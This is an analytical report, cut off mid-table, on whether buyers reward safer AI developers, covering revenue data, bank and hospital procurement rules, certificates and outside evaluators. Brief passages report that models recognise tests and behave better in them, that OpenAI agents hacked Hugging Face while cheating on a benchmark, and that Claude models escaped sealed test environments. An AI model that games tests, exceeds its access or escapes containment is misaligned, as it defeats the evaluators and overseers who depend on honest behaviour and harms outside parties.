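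Companies can reduce this risk by buying from several developers. Of the large companies that Andreessen Horowitz surveyed, 81% were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Buying from several developers limits how much any one of them can earn from being trusted, since even a customer that trusts Anthropic most has a reason to give some of its work to others.

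Wang and colleagues do not report how buyers rank safety against performance and cost, or how much more they would pay for safety. An executive can say in a survey that trust is important without giving up any accuracy or money for it.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's growth

Coding is the best-supported explanation. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, and Anthropic's strongest area among large companies is coding. The largest group of buyers is therefore paying mostly for a kind of reliability they can easily check, as theory predicts.

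The timing also gives this explanation some support. Anthropic was already presenting itself as a safety company in 2023, when its revenue was $41m, so its reputation for caution doesn't explain why sales rose sharply later. It released an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, and revenue that year was almost 12 times higher than in 2024. But revenue had already grown more than ninefold in 2024, before Claude Code existed, so it can't be the whole explanation.

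Customers also move quickly to new models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A buyer whose main concern was a proven safety record would have reason to stay with an older model that had worked well for a year, but most of the revenue comes from models too new to have such a record. Some buyers, though, may trust Anthropic enough to assume its next model will be as safe as the last.

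Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from almost 150% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, when revenue was $17bn, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks that Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practice. He says that people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. He also mentions concerns about how Anthropic retains data from its Claude Fable model, and claims that demand is seasonal. Growth of 150% in a quarter was also unlikely to last.

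In Ramp's data, spending on the newly released Astra overtook spending on Fable in September, according to Marshall. But the share of businesses paying Anthropic barely changed, at 43.8% in August and 44.8% in October. Customers seem to have kept their Anthropic accounts while sending more work to OpenAI. This is hard to reconcile with a large safety premium, since buyers paying extra for Anthropic's caution would have less reason to shift work when a rival released a better model.

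Low prices are a less likely explanation, because customers have complained about Claude's cost. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and a technology executive described the risk of companies switching to cheaper models as "existential". But businesses still paid for the most capable models. The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of the spending Ramp tracked in October, even as average prices fell.

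This willingness to pay for the best models is evidence of a capability premium, the extra revenue a developer earns because its models can do more. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, executives said closed models were worth their higher cost when they were more capable than open ones. Anthropic could be earning a safety premium as well, but that would be hard to tell from its total sales.

Cloud companies have also made Claude easier to buy. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can add it to their existing accounts, and sales through the three companies rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A company that has already approved Amazon as a supplier may find it easier to buy Claude there than to approve Anthropic separately.

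Selling through cloud companies explains only part of the growth. From 2024 to 2025, Anthropic's sales through them grew about 17-fold, from roughly $120m to $2.2bn. Its other sales grew about ninefold, from roughly $260m to $2.4bn, so demand was rising quickly even without the cloud companies. Selling through them is also expensive. Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs rose from about 10% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about 20% a year later, mostly because of fees to partners such as the cloud companies.

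Claude also enters companies through employees who already use it themselves and push for it at work. These employees are more likely to notice that Claude saves them time than that Anthropic tested it carefully before release, though they may well like it for its honesty.

SpaceXAI's share of businesses on Ramp rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, twice Anthropic's increase. Kharazian thinks it could become "the next Anthropic" because it has a strong coding product, a popular consumer agent and plentiful computing power. His reasons do not include a reputation for caution. One month of growth from a low base is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer can win business customers quickly without such a reputation.

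Safety could still matter when buyers think two models are equally good. Suppose two developers split a market evenly, and buyers responsible for 8% of all spending can't choose between their models on quality or price. If those buyers all pick the developer they consider safer, its sales rise by 8%, which is the increase the hypothetical company in the earlier break-even example needed to pay for its care. A fairly small group of undecided buyers could therefore make caution profitable, even if most of the market chose on capability alone.

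### Separating a safety premium from a capability premium

One way to look for a safety premium is to compare the prices of models that are equally capable. With enough models, a researcher could estimate

ln P = α + βA + γS + δX.

P is the price of completing a task, A is the model's measured ability, S is its measured safety, and X covers other qualities, such as speed. γ measures how much more buyers pay for a safer model when everything else is equal. If γ is 0.05, a model that scores one point higher on safety sells for about 5% more.

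Prices have to be compared per completed task, because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Suppose a careful developer charges $11 per million tokens and an equally capable rival charges $10. If the careful developer's model needs 10% fewer tokens, work that costs $10 with the rival costs $9.90 with the careful developer, so buyers pay no premium even though the price per token is 10% higher.

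There are also very few leading developers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of safety from a developer's other qualities. If Anthropic's models all scored highest on safety, γ would include everything else that buyers like about Anthropic, such as its customer support. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing models from the same developer that differ in safety. They would also have to look at sales, not just prices, because a careful developer might match its rivals' prices and gain more customers instead.

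A choice experiment avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers would show buyers pairs of imaginary contracts that differ in price, accuracy and safety, and ask them to choose. If buyers split evenly between an audited model at $108 and an otherwise identical unaudited one at $100, a typical buyer values the audit at $8. The main weakness is that buyers aren't spending real money, so they may choose safety more often than they would in a real purchase.

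Such an experiment should also separate kinds of safety. A buyer might pay $8 for a lower risk that its own data leaks and nothing for a lower risk that the model helps a stranger build a weapon. An experiment that combined the two as "safety" would measure an $8 premium and greatly overstate how much buyers would pay to prevent catastrophes.

Cloud companies may have the best data on which models businesses actually choose. A business that buys AI through Amazon can often switch between models from different developers without changing supplier, so differences in how the models are sold affect its choice less. Researchers could track spending after a rival releases a better model than Claude. Suppose retailers move 30% of their Claude spending to the new model within three months and hospitals move only 10%. The difference could mean that hospitals value Anthropic's caution more, or just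 that they take longer to approve new software.

To find out which, researchers could look at hospitals that mainly use the rival's models when Claude moves ahead by a similar amount. If slow approval is the reason, these hospitals should also move about 10% of their spending. If they move 25%, hospitals probably prefer Anthropic for some reason other than capability, and safety would be a plausible one. Ramp's payment records could support a similar test among smaller businesses, but a study of the largest customers would need data from the cloud companies or the developers.

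## What do banks, hospitals and governments demand before they buy AI?

Banks, hospitals and governments have more reason than most buyers to pay for carefully developed AI, because their mistakes can break the law and outsiders examine how they choose suppliers. But much of what they demand is an entry requirement, which a supplier must meet to be considered. A careful developer earns extra from meeting such a requirement, like the security certificate mentioned earlier, only while some of its rivals fail to meet it.

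### How an American bank buys an AI agent

Suppose a US national bank wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions about their accounts and book appointments. Its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has long given banks guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty statistical model. In April 2026 the OCC and two other federal agencies replaced the 2011 version. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30bn in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

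The April guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. In November, the OCC covered both in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the Trump administration's new term for AI. The document helps examiners inspect banks and adds no new requirements.

Separate guidance from 2023 covers suppliers of all kinds and divides the relationship into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. In September 2026 the banking agencies proposed a looser replacement, but the 2023 version remains in effect until they adopt a final one, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). In November they extended the public comment period.

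A bank first works out how much damage an AI agent could do. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists seven factors that examiners may consider: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or money, the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how easily people can explain the output, and the system's provenance. These factors place each use in one of four tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4, the lowest risk, as tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money.

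The risk tier depends more on what the bank lets the AI do than on how advanced the model is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank may therefore demand a lot from the model behind its customer service and very little from the one its staff use for drafts, so a safety premium might apply to only part of its AI spending.

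The bank then sends the supplier a questionnaire about its finances, legal compliance, information security and incident reporting. For AI, National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) suggests also asking who developed the underlying model and how the supplier handles data.

Banks often lack the bargaining power to get audit rights or the information they want from cloud and AI companies, four industry groups say in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026). They add that banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere." The report draws on a meeting of banks, technology companies and current and former regulators. Anthropic and JPMorgan Chase attended, though this does not mean they endorsed the report.

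The groups have an interest in saying this, because they want regulators to stop criticising banks for not getting information that suppliers won't sell or share. Their claim also fits poorly with the Andreessen Horowitz survey, which found that most large companies use or test models from several developers. A bank can probably leave one developer, but if the others refuse to answer the same questions, leaving won't help the bank and refusing won't lose the developer any sales.

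### Testing, contract and monitoring

The bank then validates the agent, which means testing whether it works well enough for its purpose. With an ordinary credit model, staff can examine the method and compare its predictions with what happened. The OCC recognises that these checks may not be enough for an AI system that gives varying answers, changes often and relies on another company's model, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The OCC encourages tests for invented facts, vulnerability to hostile inputs and inconsistent answers to similar questions.

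A bank can run many of these tests without the developer's help. If it asks 300 representative questions and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row. Even at 0.1%, an agent that answers a million questions a month would give 1,000 wrong answers. The bank would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

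The contract sets out what the agent may do. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that may answer account questions and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability. It recommends limits that the bank can test, such as the exact point at which the agent must stop and ask a person. The bank may also want advance notice of important changes, the right to test or switch off the agent, and a clause on who pays for errors.

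Once the agent is running, the bank has to watch for harmful actions as well as breakdowns. An agent that quotes every customer the wrong interest rate may look to engineers as if it is working normally. The OCC therefore suggests measures such as limiting the agent's permissions and letting staff suspend it. If a person has to approve the agent's actions, that person needs the time, knowledge and authority to reject them.

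These demands give the bank a reason to care about some harm to other people. Its customers are third parties to the sale between the developer and the bank, but the bank may have to compensate them if its agent misstates a fee. Supervision of this kind would raise s, the share of other people's losses that the buyer bears, in the earlier example of the employer that screens job applications. Mayer Brown reads the OCC's framework as covering harm to customers, counterparties, markets, critical operations and the bank itself, so a bank can satisfy its examiner without asking whether the same model would help a stranger build a weapon.

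### The same purchase in the European Union

European banks must follow the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025 and also covers insurers and other financial companies. Banks must keep a register of all their technology service contracts, as SAS's *Contract Checklist for the EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025) explains. Leung (2026), in *DORA Third-Party ICT Risk*, counts nine clauses that every such contract must include, with more for services that support critical functions. Regulators now directly oversee 19 technology suppliers, including major cloud companies, that they named as critical in November 2025.

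European regulators have since issued a statement on how they expect financial companies to assess frontier AI models. The statement creates no new legal duties for AI suppliers but matters to them because their customers have to respond to it, according to *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin.

DORA shows how even a strict rule can become routine for suppliers. Before it applied, banks were rushing to renegotiate contracts with thousands of technology suppliers, according to *Banks fret over vendor contracts as Dora deadline looms*. Suppliers responded with standard documents. The AI translation company DeepL has a *DORA Addendum*, which states that it meets the contract requirements when combined with DeepL's other agreements. The software company SAS gives customers a table that matches each requirement to one of SAS's documents. Once a supplier has an addendum,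 it can attach it to every sale at little cost, so having one doesn't set the supplier apart for long.

Cloud companies can weaken the distinction further. A bank that buys several developers' models through Amazon can handle much of the paperwork in its contract with Amazon, so the careful and careless developers on that platform meet many of the same contractual requirements.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay reduces what developers gain from being ready early.

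### What predictability means in a contract

Regulated buyers often say they want predictable AI, but a contract has to turn this into promises that the buyer can check.

| Contract term | What the supplier promises | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | The buyer's software keeps using the same model | The developer changes a filter or other software around the model |
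| Notice of retirement | The version stays available for a stated time after the warning | The buyer needs longer than that to test a replacement |
| Uptime | The service responds for a stated share of the time | The service responds with wrong answers |
| Repeatable output | An identical request gets an identical answer | A slightly reworded request gets a different answer |

Advance notice that a model will be retired matters most to buyers that are slow to switch. Suppose a bank needs four months to validate a new model and the developer gives two months' notice. The bank must either go without its AI agent for two months or run it on a model that it hasn't finished testing. The same terms would hardly affect a software start-up that can switch in a week.

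A promise of 99.9% uptime allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, while 99% allows more than three and a half days. Neither promise protects a buyer who loses access for political reasons. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that temporary US government restrictions on foreign use of Anthropic's most powerful models pushed foreign banks to diversify their suppliers.

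Repeatable output is hard to achieve. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, even with the setting that should always choose the likeliest next token, because the computer's arithmetic varied slightly with the number of requests it was handling at once. After they changed the software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A buyer who wants repeatability may therefore have to pay for more computing power.

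Most of these promises depend more on money and engineering than on caution. A careless developer with plenty of spare computers can offer excellent uptime. Caution can make a promise harder to keep, since a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a released model may need to change or withdraw the model at short notice. A contract could make an exception for urgent safety changes, but the bank would then have less of the predictability it wanted.

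### Hospitals and error rates

If a US hospital buys software that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes, HIPAA, the main US law on patient data, requires the supplier to sign an agreement on how it will use and protect patients' information. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally doesn't treat software that only writes notes as a medical device. But software that diagnoses patients or recommends treatment may need the FDA's permission before sale, unless it qualifies for an exemption, for example because doctors can check the reasons for its advice. Device makers can also agree on certain model updates with the FDA in advance, so that those updates don't each need a new application.

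The hospital still can't tell from any of this how often the notes are wrong. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found hallucinations, meaning content the consultation did not support, in 1.47% of sentences, and an omission rate of 3.45%. The doctors classed 44% of the hallucinations as major because they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

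At these rates, if a note has 30 sentences and errors occur independently, about 36% of notes would contain at least one hallucination and about 18% would contain a major one. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells software of this kind. The researchers found that changing the prompt and the steps around the model reduced errors, so a hospital may get more accurate notes from a better product built on the same model. The model's developer wouldn't necessarily earn the premium for that accuracy.

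Legal research tools did much worse. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 on its own. The tests date from 2024, so today's tools may be much better. Still, the best tool hallucinated about half as often as the worst, and a law firm could reasonably pay for that difference if it knew about it.

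### Government buyers

Cloud services for US federal agencies generally need a security authorisation under FedRAMP. A supplier documents its security controls, an assessor usually checks them, and the supplier must keep reporting afterwards. In April 2025 the White House told agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions and to monitor it while in use. It also told them to write contracts that make changing suppliers easier, and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

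Meeting these demands didn't let developers charge high prices at first. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their AI for $1. Google's price was 47 cents per agency. These were introductory deals, so they are weak evidence of what agencies would eventually pay. But they fit the theory that competition among qualified suppliers drives down prices and removes the reward for qualifying. Government buyers may also object to a developer's caution, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude.

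### When a requirement pays a premium

Suppose two equally capable developers compete for a bank's business. Serving the bank costs each of them $10m a year, and meeting its safety requirements costs another $0.5m.

| Situation | Likely price | What the careful developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers meet the requirement | About $10.5m | Its costs, but no safety premium |
| Only the careful developer meets it | Above $10.5m, up to what the service is worth to the bank | A safety premium |
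| The bank drops the requirement and won't pay for it | About $10m | A loss of $0.5m if it keeps the safety work and wins the contract |

A bank's entry requirement helps a careful developer even if the bank pays no premium, because a careless rival can't undercut the developer by skipping the required work. But the requirement doesn't protect a developer that spends more on safety than the bank demands, such as another $1m on research into keeping future models under control.

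Audit rights and detailed test results are the features most likely to earn a developer a higher price, because banks want them and often can't get them. A developer that offered both could stand out if banks were willing to choose it over a more capable or cheaper rival. The Consumer Bankers Association's report shows that banks want this information, but asking regulators to be lenient when suppliers refuse costs banks much less than paying a supplier to agree.

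The agencies' September proposal would weaken this demand in one way. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a bank could accept some remaining risk if it lacked the leverage to negotiate better terms. Banks at the industry meeting said citing detailed guidance helps them get information from AI companies, so vaguer guidance could leave them with less information. But if fewer developers have to disclose their test results, one that does so voluntarily is more likely to stand out.

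Regulators could also make disclosure an entry requirement by examining suppliers themselves. A day after the proposal, three of the agencies said they would look more closely at core processors, the companies that run banks' basic account systems. They will consider how transparent each company is and whether its contracts are fair. If they treated AI developers the same way, every bank would benefit from one inspection, but a developer that already disclosed its results would lose the advantage this gave it over rivals.

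Some requirements favour suppliers for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that many small technology companies don't know what banks are required to ask them, while larger ones have learnt from years of dealing with banks. A bank may therefore reject a careful start-up and approve a less careful company that is well established. A bank outside the United States that fears losing access to American models may also prefer a supplier from another country, however careful the American developers are.

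Evidence that regulated buyers pay more for the same model is lacking, and the evidence on whether they stay longer is mixed. The expense of validating a new model does give them a reason to stay. If testing a replacement costs a bank $400,000 and the new model would save it $300,000 a year, switching saves money only if the bank uses the new model for more than 16 months. This helps the current supplier keep its price up, but a careless supplier would have the same advantage if it had passed the bank's tests first.

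Foreign banks have nevertheless started to look for other suppliers, partly because of cost. Supervisors also give banks reasons to keep an alternative ready. In its framework, the OCC asks how a bank would maintain critical operations if an AI system failed, and suggests recording a fallback for each use. A bank that has tested a second model can switch to it within days, so the need to validate a replacement no longer ties it to one supplier.

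## Can buyers tell a careful developer from a careless one?

A bank can test an AI agent on its own customers' questions, but it needs other evidence to judge the company that trained the model. Developers publish test results, and outsiders certify, audit and grade the developers. This evidence helps a buyer only if careless developers find it hard to produce.

In the lemons example, buyers value careful AI at 110 and careless AI at 100, being careful costs a developer 6, and half of all developers are careful. Suppose buyers can't see whether a developer is careful, but can see whether it has passed some check. The last column shows how much more a careful developer could then charge, on average, than a careless one.

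| Invented check | Careful developers that pass | Careless developers that pass | Price after a pass | Price after a fail | Average reward for care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine certificate | 90% | 80% | 105.3 | 103.3 | 0.2 |
| Fairly good test | 90% | 20% | 108.2 | 101.1 | 4.9 |
| Excellent test | 95% | 5% | 109.5 | 100.5 | 8.1 |

Only the excellent test makes care worth its cost of 6. A check that nearly every developer passes is almost worthless to a careful one, however much work it takes to pass.

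### What a buyer can look up

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. The developer decides what to include. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says it includes outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". A buyer can learn from a card about the behaviours the developer measured, but comparing two cards is risky. If one lists ten faults and the other lists two, the first developer may have built a worse model or looked harder for faults.

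Benchmark scores are easier to compare because every model answers the same questions. But customers use products whose instructions, data and safeguards can change the error rate a lot, as the doctors who checked AI-written notes found. Models can also recognise some tests and behave better in them. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of real uses, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured failure rate would be 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate.

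Outside evaluators are more independent, but they mostly study dangers that buyers have little reason to pay to prevent. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists what outsiders examined for GPT-5, including deception, offensive hacking and help with laboratory biology. A bank choosing a customer-service agent would learn little from these tests about whether the agent will quote customers the wrong interest rate.

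Outside tests can still correct a developer's reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic once tested each other's released models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than a Claude model, meaning it behaved more as its developer intended. A buyer who relied on Anthropic's name might have guessed the opposite. But the tests used simulated high-stakes situations, and both models are now old.

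ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. A certificate is good evidence that a company has these procedures. The standard sets no maximum error rate for the company's models, so a certificate predicts little about how they behave.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers' safety practices, partly using their answers to its survey. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic its highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C. Both companies' models have since broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark, and Claude models escaped from test environments that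 Anthropic had meant to seal off.

This doesn't prove the grades wrong, because a developer with a lower grade may have had worse incidents without noticing or admitting them. A proper test would compare grades with later failures, but it would be hard to run because the United States has no standard, compulsory system for reporting AI failures and the Institute grades only a handful of companies.

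### The case that the market can't recognise responsible AI

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that companies which invest heavily in safety can't prove it to the people who might reward them. They give three reasons:

- Buyers can't distinguish a trustworthy system from one with the same marketing.
- Evaluators test models and their outputs instead of the effects of a system in use.
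- Existing measures record whether a system avoids harm, but not whether it does any good, so companies stop improving once they meet the minimum.

The paper compares ten standards, laws and tools. It rates six, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, as giving the market no signal. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate that consumers can see, gets a strong rating. The researchers assigned these ratings themselves from published documents, so they are informed opinions, not measurements of what buyers noticed.

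In a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought they had the expertise to judge those practices, and 14%, or about eight people, rated their ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is too small to give precise percentages, but investors are unlikely to pay much for a quality they can't assess, even if they believe it helps companies financially.

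The evidence about buyers is thinner. A 2025 Pew survey found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The survey measures general distrust and doesn't show whether a hospital's purchasing department can tell two suppliers apart. Papakonstantinou and colleagues claim that careful companies earn no premium, but they rely on Akerlof's lemons argument and give no prices or contracts as evidence.

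The claim that buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one is too broad for ordinary reliability, which businesses can check for themselves. It is much more convincing for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't verify even after purchase, such as keeping future models under control.

Openness may not solve the problem. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a developer that documents its model's weaknesses for buyers also reveals them to regulators, rivals and people who might sue it. A rival that publishes little avoids these risks. Buyers also have to take the developer's word for what it discloses.

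### Certificates and disclosure as remedies

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose an independent certificate with several levels. Assessors would examine systems in use, measure benefits as well as risks, and produce results that buyers could compare. The lowest level would rely on evidence many companies already collect, such as test results and incident records, and higher levels would need stronger proof that the system helps people. They base the proposal on LEED, which certifies green buildings at four levels and doesn't require a perfect score on any one criterion.

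They also cite SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data. No law required it, but suppliers adopted it because business buyers began to demand it. This is an encouraging example of how demand can raise standards, but a poor example of a safety premium, because a certificate that every supplier needs becomes an entry requirement. Certificates with different levels could preserve some of the reward if buyers paid more for the higher ones.

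Because of the emphasis on benefit, a note-taking tool that saves doctors an hour a day could reach a high level even if the company behind its model supervises training badly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues do want assessors to consider how developers train models, but a buyer who sees only the final level wouldn't know how much training counted toward it.

Some people object that companies lack the measurements needed for certification, but the researchers reply that leading developers already produce much of the evidence. Others would prefer regulation, which the researchers say is necessary but often slow. The objection that buyers may care more about price, speed or brand is harder to dismiss. The researchers concede that a certificate would then achieve little unless purchasing rules, investors and insurers took it into account.

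Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want purchasers and investors to put pressure on developers through insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investor due diligence. All four would depend on developers disclosing the same kinds of information in the same form. An audit could let an outsider examine trade secrets and publish only the conclusions, which would give buyers some assurance without helping rivals.

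Their formula for the value of an AI investment shows why a selfish buyer might pay for this information:

value = E − λσ.

E is the return the buyer expects, σ is how much that return could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a company expects $10m from an AI system, with σ at $8m and λ at 0.5. The system is worth $10m − 0.5 × $8m = $6m to the company. If an audit reduces σ to $4m, the value rises to $10m − 0.5 × $4m = $8m, so the company would pay up to $2m for the audit even though it expects the same return.

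But E counts only the buyer's own gains and losses, so under the formula most customers have almost no reason to pay for an audit of third-party harm. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

Requiring every developer to report the same tests in the same form would also reduce the penalty for honesty. When disclosure is voluntary, the developer with the fullest report can look like the one with the most faults.

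### Why auditors can fail

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a firm earns $2m a year from auditing a developer and expects to lose the contract if it publishes a harsh report. If the developer deserves a harsh report, a lenient one is more profitable unless it would cost the firm at least as much in other business. The pressure to be lenient is greater if the two companies also work together elsewhere.

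Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company, was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

Non-profit evaluators can refuse developers' money, but they still need developers' permission to examine internal models. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, examined several developers' most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The developers approved what private information METR could disclose. An evaluator that expects to examine a developer's models again has some reason to keep that developer happy.

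A government could pay auditors instead, though it would have to choose carefully what to pay them for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a government that wants thorough audits but can't tell a thorough auditor from a superficial one. Every developer must have an auditor. Events happen in this order:

1. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good methods.
2. Developers see what the auditors have chosen.
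3. Each developer decides whether to be careful.

In the main example, being thorough costs an auditor 1. A thorough auditor catches a careless developer 60% of the time, and a superficial one never does. The government can spend 1.2 on the auditor per developer audited. The auditors' profits depend on how the government pays them.

| What developers do | Pay per catch: thorough auditor | Pay per catch: superficial auditor | Pay unless auditor misses something: thorough | Pay unless auditor misses something: superficial |
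|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Paying auditors only when they catch a careless developer discourages thorough audits, even though it looks efficient because the government pays only for results. A thorough auditor frightens developers into being careful, so it has nobody to catch and loses what it spent. Auditors therefore learn to be superficial, and developers then learn that they can be careless. Buyers get a false impression of safety because every developer has still passed an audit.

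The better method pays every auditor and takes the money back if the auditor misses a careless developer. This rewards auditors for deterring carelessness as well as for finding it. When developers respond to thorough audits, thoroughness is profitable if the payment exceeds its extra cost, which is 1 here. The payment would have to be larger if superficial auditors could sometimes keep it by luck.

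This method has limits even in the model. If developers become careful whatever the auditors do, a superficial auditor earns 1.2 and a thorough one earns 0.2, so auditors become less thorough and carelessness can return. If developers are careless whatever the auditors do, neither method makes thoroughness pay at these figures. Stricter audits can also do harm by slowing companies down when the risks are low. A detection rate of about 60% worked best in the model, because higher rates discouraged companies from taking some risks that society would have wanted them to take.

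The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), starts with 50 AI companies and finds that the payments work less well with about ten. Few companies build the most advanced models, so this is a serious limitation. The government also has to find out later what the auditors missed. It could do that for wrong medical advice, but it might discover only after a catastrophe that an auditor had missed the risk.

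### What changed in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both then tried to keep strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

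By 15 October, Anthropic had agreed to more generous terms with METR. Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public.

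Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs approval to publish, so a buyer who reads that Anthropic has "independent evaluators" has to ask which one wrote the report. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or rivals. This is a fair reason to use evaluators, and it also gives the company grounds for redactions.

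A month later, OpenAI announced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

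Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the arrangements to deepen.

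Goodfire's reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work. That work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives buyers less information for judging how careful OpenAI is.

Good access doesn't guarantee a good investigation. Three outside researchers studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

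Employees also have to feel able to speak. OpenAI recently fired three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

The new arrangements differ in how far anyone can enforce them.

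| Signal | What it could tell buyers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
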